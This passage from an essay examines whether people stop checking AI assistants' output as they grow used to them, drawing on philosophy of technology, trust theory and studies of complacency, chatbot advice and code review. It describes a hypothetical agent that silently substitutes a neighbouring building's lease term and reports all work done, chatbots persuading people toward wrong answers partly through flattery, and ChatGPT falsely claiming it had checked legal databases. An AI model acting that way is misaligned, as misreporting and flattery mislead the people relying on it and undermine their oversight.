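A chatbot looks like a counterexample to the argument. If users meet it as a quasi-other, in Ihde's sense, they are aware of it throughout the conversation. Wheeler considers a related objection, that the work smart machines do is too much like thinking for them to go unnoticed. He replies that the brain categorises and infers without its owner noticing, so sophistication alone does not keep a machine from being transparent in this way. He acknowledges that this leaves open whether any smart machine must resist transparency. It also does not settle whether a machine that answers in the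 first person can go unnoticed.

A better reply is that noticing a chatbot as a quasi-other is different from noticing it as a source that may be wrong. People often notice a charming, well-read friend without questioning anything the friend says. Heersmink and colleagues argue that treating a chatbot as human-like tends to increase trust. The pause before a reply can feel like thinking, and the reply is in clear, confident language, which people ordinarily take as a sign that a speaker knows the subject. They mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was so impressed by his conversations with the company's LaMDA system that he claimed it was conscious. He probably paid closer attention to the chatbot than most users do, yet Heersmink and colleagues think he was mistaken about it.

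Chatbots therefore don't fit the second step well, but their errors can still go unquestioned. People usually ask a chatbot things they don't know, so few wrong answers will clash with what they already know. Users miss these errors because they trust the chatbot and lack the knowledge to catch them, and making the chatbot more noticeable would not obviously change either. But exchanging whole questions and answers does give users time to stop, reread the reply and look something up before acting on it.

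### Suggestions that enter an intention

An inline suggestion may leave no such gap. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) opens with a conversation at a conference. A speaker says that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring "but his writing is too …" and gets stuck. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses the word to finish the sentence. The opinion is the speaker's, but the colleague supplied the word that completed it, as writing software can now do.

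They call this *midtention*, from "intention" and "extension". It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person still feels, to some degree, like its author. Two loops have to interlock. In one, the writer produces words, reads them and revises what they meant to say. In the other, the system adds a word, takes the lengthened text as its new input and adds the next. The loops interlock only if the writer adopts what the system offers. If the writer ignores every suggestion, the loops run side by side and there is no midtention.

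Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo rank such processes by *depth*, meaning how finely the two contributions mix. Conversations, in which people or machines exchange whole texts or paragraphs, are at the shallow end. Midtention begins with units smaller than a sentence, such as single words or even letters. A second scale, *width*, measures how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. A wide system can offer phrases that sound like the writer, which makes them easier to adopt and harder to pick out afterwards.

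They borrow an example from Pérez-Verdugo's earlier work to show why this differs from skill with a hammer. A smart tennis racket adjusts the player's strokes mid-swing. The player feels an uninterrupted flow, just as with an ordinary racket, but that feeling is no longer evidence that the player alone directs the stroke. Philosophers could treat transparency as a sign of control because earlier tools had no built-in aims that could shape the action.

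This is the strongest case for the argument because the user may lose track of the source while writing. An hour later, the manager may not remember which half of a sentence the software proposed. People question their own sentences, but they are unlikely to ask which documents those sentences were based on.

Adopting a suggestion can be a way of checking it, but only for some suggestions. The speaker at the conference can tell that "abstruse" is the right word because it only has to fit what the speaker meant. Suppose the manager types "We will give you" and the software offers "one day's notice". The phrase may feel just as right because it fits what the manager meant, but it could still contradict the lease. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add that people may also adopt suggestions out of trust or laziness, or for fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Their account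 is conceptual and includes no figures for how often any of this happens.

In one of their imagined cases, a diner ordering fish hesitates over the wine, and a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of a white that suits the meal and the diner's taste. The wine's producer has paid for the recommendation. Two other wines on the list might have suited just as well, and the diner cannot now say whether this one was what they wanted. Checking what the glasses said would reveal nothing false. To question the choice, the diner would have to remember that the name came from the glasses and ask who had paid for the recommendation.

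### Notes of a conversation

Automatic note-taking systems go unnoticed for a different reason. A doctor needs no skill to forget about a system that listens to a consultation and drafts the record, because the doctor is looking at the patient and doesn't need to attend to the system until the consultation is over. The doctor then has to approve the draft, so it is clear that the system wrote it when the doctor can best compare it with memory.

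The problem is greatest with omissions. Suppose the patient mentioned getting a rash years ago after taking penicillin, and the draft leaves it out. The first step of the argument requires an output that someone could attend to as a claim, and an omission isn't one. A doctor could read every word with suspicion and find nothing false. To catch the error, the doctor has to recall the conversation and ask what is missing, which is easier two minutes after the patient leaves than at the end of a day with thirty patients.

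By the time another doctor opens the record, it may carry the first doctor's name and no sign of how it was produced. If the second doctor fails to question it, the reason is that information about its source was lost when the note passed from one doctor to the other. Transparency-in-use does not explain the failure, because the second doctor has no practised relation to the note-taking system and may never have used it.

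### Agents in the background

An agent that works in the background takes this further, because nobody is using it the way a carpenter uses a hammer. The manager might ask an agent on Friday evening to update the notice periods in the letter templates for twelve buildings, using the lease for each, and then go home. While the agent works, the manager isn't doing anything skilled with it, so the second step, about where attention goes in skilled use, doesn't apply.

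Yet an agent's errors can be the hardest to notice. Suppose the lease for one building is missing from the folder, and the agent copies the term from the building next door. If its Monday report reads "All twelve templates updated", it doesn't mention the missing file, and nothing looks unfinished. Even a manager who is thinking about the agent while reading, and who knows that agents make mistakes, has no reason to suspect one template more than another.

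Such work can still be easy to check if the user decides to. Checking twelve templates and twelve leases takes perhaps half an hour, and the user would notice at once that the twelfth lease was missing. An agent that deletes files or sends letters as it works leaves less opportunity for checking, because it may do harm before its report arrives.

### The conclusion that survives

The original argument conflates two reasons why a user doesn't question an error: the error is hard to see, and the user has stopped thinking about the assistant. The fourth step supports the first reason, which holds whether or not the user notices the assistant. A wrong notice period looks as correct to a manager in the first week as it does later. The manager checks drafts that week out of caution about a new product, not because anything in them looks wrong.

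Whether an assistant goes unnoticed matters here only if noticing it makes people more likely to check its output. This is most plausible for text suggestions, because a writer who has forgotten that a phrase came from the software has lost a reason to look it up. The connection is much weaker with chatbots, where noticing may even go along with greater trust. Neither Wheeler nor Heersmink and colleagues measured how large the effect is in practice.

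A narrower claim does follow. When users lose sight of the source, and an error conflicts with nothing they know or are thinking about, they will question it only if something outside fluent use prompts them, such as a routine, a rule or another person. They are therefore less likely to start questioning the error, but doing so is no harder.

It also means that a user can pay attention to the assistant without checking its output, or the reverse. One manager might marvel at the assistant all day and still send the letter with the wrong notice period. Another might hardly think about it but, out of a habit of checking the lease before promising any tenant a date, change "one day" to "two".

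## What studies show about ease, practice and checking

Few studies measure whether people stop noticing an AI assistant as they get used to it. Most measure something related, such as how often people follow wrong answers, how confident they feel or how much they approve without looking. If a manager sends a letter with the wrong notice period, a researcher who counts such errors would record the same result whether the manager forgot that the assistant wrote the letter or remembered and trusted it.

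These studies can therefore show that people miss errors, and sometimes what helps people catch them. Attributing the missed errors to transparency-in-use requires a further inference, and much of the evidence fits other explanations at least as well.

### Pilots, operators and competing tasks

Psychologists began studying how people supervise machines long before chatbots, chiefly in cockpits and control rooms. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed that research and proposed a single explanation for two failings that others had usually treated separately. Automation complacency occurs when people monitor a system less because they expect it to work. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of looking at the evidence. Someone with this bias may overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or follow a recommendation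 that the instruments contradict.

People became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not solve the problem. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

The finding that practice does not remove complacency is discouraging for anyone who hopes the manager will become more careful with experience, but it does not show that practice causes complacency. The mechanism also differs from transparency-in-use. An operator who neglects a gauge while handling something else would see the fault if he looked back at it. The manager is already looking at the draft, and a second look at "one day's notice" would not show whether it is right. The older research is a better guide to a manager who sends off drafts while talking on the telephone.

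### Wrong answers to short puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

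In the first experiment, 359 people worked through seven problems in a laboratory; 121 of them had no help, and the other 238 could choose to open a chatbot inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed it 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot also felt surer of themselves, with average confidence of 77.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent among those without access. Confidence was not reliably lower in those who had faced more wrong answers.

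The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether rewards and immediate feedback would help participants do better. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out at once whether each answer was right. The other group got neither rewards nor feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems that people answered correctly. The two right-hand columns include problems for which they chose not to open the chatbot.

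| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| **Third experiment, no reward or feedback** | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| **Third experiment, reward and feedback** | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Reward and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Participants also followed right answers a little more often, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. The same group received both reward and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Even in this group, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time.

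Haste is another possible explanation for the manager's mistake, and the second experiment tested it by giving some of its 485 participants thirty seconds per problem. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time under the limit and 74.6 per cent without it, so time pressure did not make them noticeably more compliant. It did make overriding the chatbot less useful. In the pooled data, people under time pressure who overrode a wrong answer gave another wrong answer about seven times in ten. A right answer from the chatbot also helped people more when they were in a hurry. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right, compared with 32.6 per cent on problems without the chatbot.

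Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they classify 73.2 per cent of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong as surrender. This probably overstates how often people failed to think, because Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answer a person gave. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers in the first experiment were also wrong. Someone who thought about the ball, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would still be counted as surrendering. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of the chatbot's effect, because access to it was assigned at random.

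The experiments also have little to do with tools that go unnoticed. Participants had to open the chatbot and ask it a question, so they knew where the answer came from. The answers were also unusually easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which contradicts the question. People will evidently leave a claim unchecked even when they know its source and have everything they need to test it. Participants who reported more trust in AI on a short questionnaire were more likely to follow a wrong answer, while those who scored higher on a timed intelligence test were less likely to.

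*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice can discourage people from withholding judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The study leaves open three explanations. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit themselves when an answer is already in front of them, or a fluent answer may suppress the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. Only the last explanation comes close to the philosophers' worry about smooth use.

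In that study the AI was wrong almost every time, and in Shaw and Nave's it was wrong about half the time. Neither resembles using an assistant whose drafts have been good for three months. The experiments show how people handle frequent errors, but a user who has seen almost none might be even more trusting, or might find a rare odd answer more striking.

### Advice without feedback

An office worker often learns of an assistant's mistakes late or never. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how this affects trust. Participants first answered thirty questions with two options each, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing.

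Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each discussion. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation measured how persuasive the chatbot still was.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learnt which chatbot to trust. The always-right chatbot persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, a chatbot's record made no reliable difference. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent.

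Clark's Temp2 could learn to discount her thermometer because its false readings had effects she could feel. Participants without feedback could judge only from the conversation, and a false argument about physics sounded about as good to them as a true one, so the failure was silent. Five conversations give less practice than three months, but it isn't obvious that more conversations of the same kind would have helped.

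Participants also relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning and drew back only when they saw evidence that it had been wrong. The manager did the opposite, checking every draft in the first week and few in the third month. A person who answers to tenants may well be warier at first than a student with nothing at stake, but the difference suggests that users don't always start out cautious and relax with practice.

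Participants in these experiments argued with the chatbot for several minutes, so they could not have overlooked it. The results support the view that people can be fully aware of a quasi-other and still not question what it tells them. They fit less well with the suggestion that people trust chatbots because chatbots seem human. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted human advisers 65 per cent of the time and chatbots 83 per cent of the time. A good record also increased trust in human advisers less than it did in chatbots. Polish may affect trust more than resemblance to a person does. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

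Jones and colleagues measured reliance rather than checking. They told participants not to use outside sources such as Google or textbooks while answering the questions, whereas the manager can open the lease. Someone who expects to look something up later may agree with an adviser for now.

### Everyday writing at work

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 about tasks they had done with generative AI. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits the laboratory results, but it rests on people's memories of their own thinking. Such memories are especially weak evidence about transparency-in-use, because someone who stopped noticing the assistant would have trouble saying later what they failed to consider. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI reduced people's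 effort or whether people felt more confident in it on tasks that needed little effort.

Experiments on slanted writing assistants come closer to showing what happens when a writer loses track of where a phrase came from. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants did not notice the slant, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not remove its effect.

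The failure of the warnings is evidence against the idea that reminding people of the source will make them question it. But participants already knew that an assistant was making suggestions. They missed a tendency across many suggestions, which is harder to see than a single false statement. An opinion also isn't wrong in the way that a misstated notice period is. A writer may know that the assistant is biased, read its argument and still find it convincing.

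In a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues reported in 2025, primary care doctors reviewed AI-written draft replies to patients, some of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. Most of the doctors missed errors, and they sent some of the faulty drafts unedited.

Counting how much clinicians change AI-drafted notes doesn't show how carefully they checked the notes. A doctor who changes nothing may have read the note carefully and found it correct, or may not have read it. Even a doctor who changes a great deal may be improving the style and not notice that the note omits a penicillin rash. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know what was wrong with each note before the doctor saw it, and they can know this by planting errors themselves. Even then, a missed error doesn't show whether the doctor had forgotten about the system, trusted it or was tired.

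### What practised users do

Most laboratory participants are new to the assistant they are using, so evidence about practice has to come from people at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks the user to approve each action by default, though users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40 per cent.

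Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 per cent of its turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they had not simply become less vigilant. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners inspect each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

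That is plausible, though the figures don't establish it. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, but once they no longer approve each step, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. Part of the increase may therefore be the same amount of supervision in a different form, or even less supervision. Not every interruption is a correction. Users interrupted most often, in 32 per cent of cases, to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had what they needed or wanted to do the next step personally. The people who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, so they may have differed from the rest at the start.

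Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, a user who intervenes less may be trusting it as much as it deserves rather than becoming complacent. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many of the remaining mistakes users caught.

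Other data also suggest that programmers are far from passive. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows users pushing back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, typically by asking for a correction once the agent has finished. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. But users can only push back on what they notice. One would expect attentive users to make many corrections if a tool often fails visibly, and the correction rate does not show how many failures they miss.

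### Do people question finished work less?

The manager's assistant produces letters that look ready to send. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides evidence on whether people question work less when it looks finished. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 12.3 per cent of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

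In these conversations, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

These gaps are small, and Anthropic offers several explanations for them. Users may think that work that looks finished doesn't need questioning. But designing a web page involves fewer facts to check than asking about the law, and users can test a program by running it. The last possibility, that users check the work outside the conversation, matters most here because the study covered only the conversations. If the manager checked the notice period against the lease in another window and corrected the letter by hand, the transcript would look as if the manager had accepted the polished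 draft without question.

The same study found that people who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who did not. This does not show that staying in the conversation makes people more critical, because questioning an answer prolongs the conversation, and a longer conversation offers more chances to question something. Some tasks also call for both refining and questioning.

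### Experts who delegate more

Practice with an assistant is different from knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers subject knowledge in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task.

Experts handed over more work at a time. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to twelve actions and 3,200 words, so experts had more to check per instruction. They also did better. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those with an expert user still ended in success confirmed by the transcript, for instance because tests passed, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent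 for everyone else.

The ratings cannot support the conclusion that experts check less often but more effectively. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so catching mistakes made a person more likely to count as an expert. To find out whether experts catch more errors, researchers would have to identify experts by some other means.

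The study gives a useful example of how expert checking might work. An accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, then spots the unusual case that the script gets wrong at month-end. The accountant checks little of the code and focuses on the place where an error would matter. An experienced letting agent might do the same by telling the assistant to quote the notice clause in every draft and checking only that clause. The statistics would show such a user as someone who delegates heavily and seldom intervenes.

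However, Parasuraman and Manzey found that expertise did not remove complacency among people who were expert in their own work. An agent who knows exactly where mistakes occur may still fail to check there when busy.

### A company that doubled its output

If fluent use made people careless, we would expect the quality of work to fall as AI did more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company as AI took on more of its work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging them. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

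The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Yet the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

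Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

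The decline in scrutiny affected all changes, not just AI-authored ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, people were no less likely to review the AI-authored ones. AI-authored changes also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. The obvious cause of the decline is volume. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

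This is closer to complacency under competing demands than to transparency-in-use. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may know from its label that an AI system wrote it, but have twenty more changes to review that day.

### What reverts leave out

He and colleagues rightly treat the stable revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the new code had been full of serious faults, developers would probably have had to undo much of it. The AI reviewers may also have caught mistakes that human reviewers used to catch. But reverts are a poor measure of unnoticed errors, because a developer has to discover a fault before reverting the code that contains it.

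In the simplest case,

share undone = share faulty × share of faults that people find and undo

In an invented example, 4 per cent of changes contain a fault, and developers find and undo half of them. The revert rate is then 2 per cent, and another 2 per cent of changes stay in the product with a fault. If the share of faulty changes rises to 6 per cent and developers find only a third of them, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the share of changes left faulty doubles to 4 per cent. A measure that depends on people finding faults is therefore badly suited to detecting when they check less carefully.

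The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times with heavy AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, which would reduce the share of reverts by about 22 per cent. That fall could mean that the work had become more reliable, or that errors were accumulating faster than anyone was finding them.

Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and some faults take months to appear. Others make code harder to maintain without causing a failure that would prompt someone to revert the change. In the manager's office, the nearest equivalent to a revert is a second letter correcting the first, which nobody will send if the tenant doesn't know what the lease says.

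### Reviewers elsewhere

Studies of other software projects give mixed evidence on whether people check AI's work less closely. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0 per cent of the merged open-source changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. AI-assisted changes by contributors with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

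*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted or counted in the data, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers react to it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. The study cites this as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention, but cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, as would longer changes in which many lines are routine.

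*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a different result from Zhong and colleagues. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. This need not contradict the findings about neglect. A sample of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed, so projects could be accepting more AI-generated code without discussion while examining the rest more thoroughly. Reviewers may also have needed the extra rounds because the code required more repair, not because they were more suspicious of it.

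None of these studies recorded whether reviewers were thinking about the AI system. They describe how teams handle a large increase in new code, and teams could respond in much the same way if people had written the code.

### Testing whether noticing matters

The evidence supports some steps of the five-step argument better than others. The experiments with puzzles and advice strongly support the claim that errors can pass without disturbing the user. They also support the claim that something has to prompt people to question an assistant, though what prompted them was learning the correct answer, not a breakdown in use. Research on complacency supports a version of the claim that attention goes to the task, but there a second task drew people's attention away from the first.

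Almost no research has tested whether people who lose sight of a source also fail to question it. In the experiments with the clearest results, participants knew they were dealing with an AI system. The studies of practised users followed people for longer but did not measure what they were aware of. Research on slanted suggestions comes closest to testing the link, and there reminding participants of the source did not help.

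A direct test would vary how noticeable the assistant is and keep everything else the same. Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people who answer tenants' messages to three groups, and all of them use an assistant for six weeks. Everyone receives the same drafts and can open the lease with one click. The first group sees each draft in ordinary type, as though they had written it themselves. The second sees it inside a coloured border that marks it as the assistant's. The third sees an equally bright border that shows only which building the tenant lives in. Without the third group, the researchers could not tell whether the second group checked more because the border reminded them that the assistant wrote the draft or because any bright border makes people slow down.

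If each person received forty drafts a day and one draft in fifty contained an error, each would receive 24 errors over thirty working days. Half would be obvious, such as another tenant's name in the greeting, and half would be easy to miss, such as a wrong notice period. The researchers would hold back every letter until they had corrected it.

They would also need to measure noticing separately from checking. At random moments, they could prompt participants to report what they had just been thinking about. At the end of a day, they could show participants phrases from their letters and ask which ones the assistant had written. The software would log each time someone opened the lease before sending a letter. Once a week, the researchers would ask participants to estimate how many drafts in a hundred contain a mistake, to separate inattention from trust. In the final week, they would give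 half of the first group the border that marks the assistant's words, to see whether practised users' checking recovers when the source is obvious again.

The philosophers' argument will gain the support it now lacks if people with unmarked drafts forget which phrases are the assistant's and open the lease less often, while rating the assistant no more reliable than the others do. If they forget but open the lease just as often, forgetting the source does no harm. If checking declines equally in all three groups as people come to rate the assistant more highly, growing trust is the better explanation. If people who think about the assistant all day still catch only the misplaced names, making it more noticeable will not protect the tenant from a wrong notice period.

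## When it is reasonable to rely on AI without checking

The property manager relies on the office clock, the calculator and the plumber's word that a boiler is safe, and checks almost none of them. Checking them all would leave too little time for other work. So the people in the studies were not necessarily wrong every time they didn't check. The manager's mistake may have been choosing the wrong drafts to leave unchecked, rather than leaving any unchecked.

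### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defends the habit of not questioning things. Most philosophers of trust hold that we can trust only people and other agents, and merely rely on objects, because trusting involves expecting goodwill, commitment or a response to our needs. Nguyen argues that people can have another form of trust in a rope, the ground or an online calendar, as well as in a doctor.

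To trust X to do P, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to turn aside doubts about accepting it. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope but keeps worrying about it, while an experienced climber relies on the same rope without thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen noticed the difference in himself after another driver hit his car head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

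Unquestioning trust often accompanies transparency-in-use, but either can occur alone. Such trust can also coexist with general doubts. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how fallible memory is and knows that hers is fallible too. She still trusts her memory as long as she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment. Similarly, the manager may sincerely agree that AI makes mistakes and then send the next draft without reading it.

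Nguyen thinks we need this attitude because our minds are limited. He compares trust with intentions, drawing on the philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton. Someone who has decided where to have dinner doesn't reconsider with every small change in appetite or bank balance, though they would if the restaurant caught fire. Settling the question frees them to think about other things. Trust similarly settles questions about outside resources.

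This is a good argument for leaving most things unquestioned, but it gives us no way to choose which. It would support trusting the assistant on notice periods just as much as on spelling. Nguyen's account lets the manager separate the two, because trust is usually limited to a particular function, as when we trust a doctor about medicine but not about jazz.

Nguyen also describes a neutral state, which he calls non-trust, following the philosopher Katherine Hawley. On an ordinary hiking path, for example, he doesn't test every step, but he looks down when the ground gets bumpy. This works because walkers can feel the bumps, but it doesn't work when an AI fails without giving the user any sign.

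### The vulnerability that trust creates

Trust makes people more efficient by removing checks, but this also leaves them exposed, so Nguyen thinks nobody can have the efficiency without some of the vulnerability. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whichever of them is at the shop buys everything on it. This lets his spouse add an item directly to his plans, but Google, which runs the service, could also change those plans by adding or deleting a line.

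Digital services add a further risk because they change. A search engine contains modules from many suppliers, who revise them all the time, so its behaviour may change without its users knowing. Nguyen calls people *technologically gullible* if they eagerly adopt each new technology without considering what they are letting into their lives. The manager was more careful and checked every draft for the first week. But the company behind the assistant may have replaced the underlying model since then, in which case the manager would be trusting a system that nobody in the office had tested.

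Nguyen describes how the climbing coach Arno Ilgner teaches people to trust their equipment by having them climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, again and again, until they are bored. Each fall relaxes the climber and also tests the rope, since the climber would notice if it broke. The manager also grows more relaxed with each draft sent, but sending a draft tests very little. After three months the manager may feel as secure as a climber who has fallen a thousand times, though nobody has checked most of the letters against a lease.

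### Calibrated trust

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system only as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Heersmink and colleagues treat it as the ideal for users of language models, but they don't hold users solely responsible for achieving it. They adopt the philosopher Karen Jones's view that being trustworthy includes signalling what others can and can't depend on you for. An assistant that sounds as sure about a lease it hasn't read as it does about its spelling doesn't signal this.

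Too much checking is also poor calibration. Someone who reworks every sum from a reliable calculator wastes time and may introduce mistakes. To stay calibrated, a person can review the evidence from time to time, decide what to trust the system with, and keep to that decision until something important changes. They don't need to judge every output afresh, which would defeat the purpose of trust as Nguyen describes it.

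The difficulty is getting the evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. He listed five possible signs:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of their competence, including qualifications
- their interests and biases
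- their track records

A layperson often can't judge two experts' evidence but may notice that one has an answer to every objection and the other has none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

Smoothness is an even poorer guide to reliability with AI. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that people who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics, so a physicist's style is some reason to believe what they write. A language model trained on expert prose can acquire the style without the knowledge.

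Interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI user can often learn how the maker earns its money. This is a reason for caution when an assistant recommends a product, but it gives little help in judging whether a notice period is correct.

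### When agreement counts

Asking a second chatbot is a useful check on the first only if its agreement adds evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if a thousand followers agree, they add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

He shows this with probabilities. If source X asserts a hypothesis H, the strength of that evidence is the ratio

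P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false)

When Y also asserts H, we multiply X's ratio by the corresponding ratio for Y, given that X has asserted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X would assert H 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. X's ratio is then 9, which raises an even chance to 90 per cent. If Y is equally good and reached its view independently, the combined ratio is 81 and the probability rises to almost 99 per cent. But if Y repeats X whether or not X is right, Y's ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90 per cent.

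Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle holds in general and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. It is still sensible to ask whether the second source could have avoided the first one's mistake. Two chatbots that learnt from much the same text may share an error. Neither can correct a mistake about a lease it hasn't seen, but the user can by reading the lease.

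Magnus also sees little value in asking several chatbots, or the same one several times. He recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Magnus asks why people would consult a chatbot if they are going to look in traditional sources anyway. One answer is that a result may be much easier to check than to find, as with the Lean proof. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute after a system has taken an hour to find it.

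### Track records

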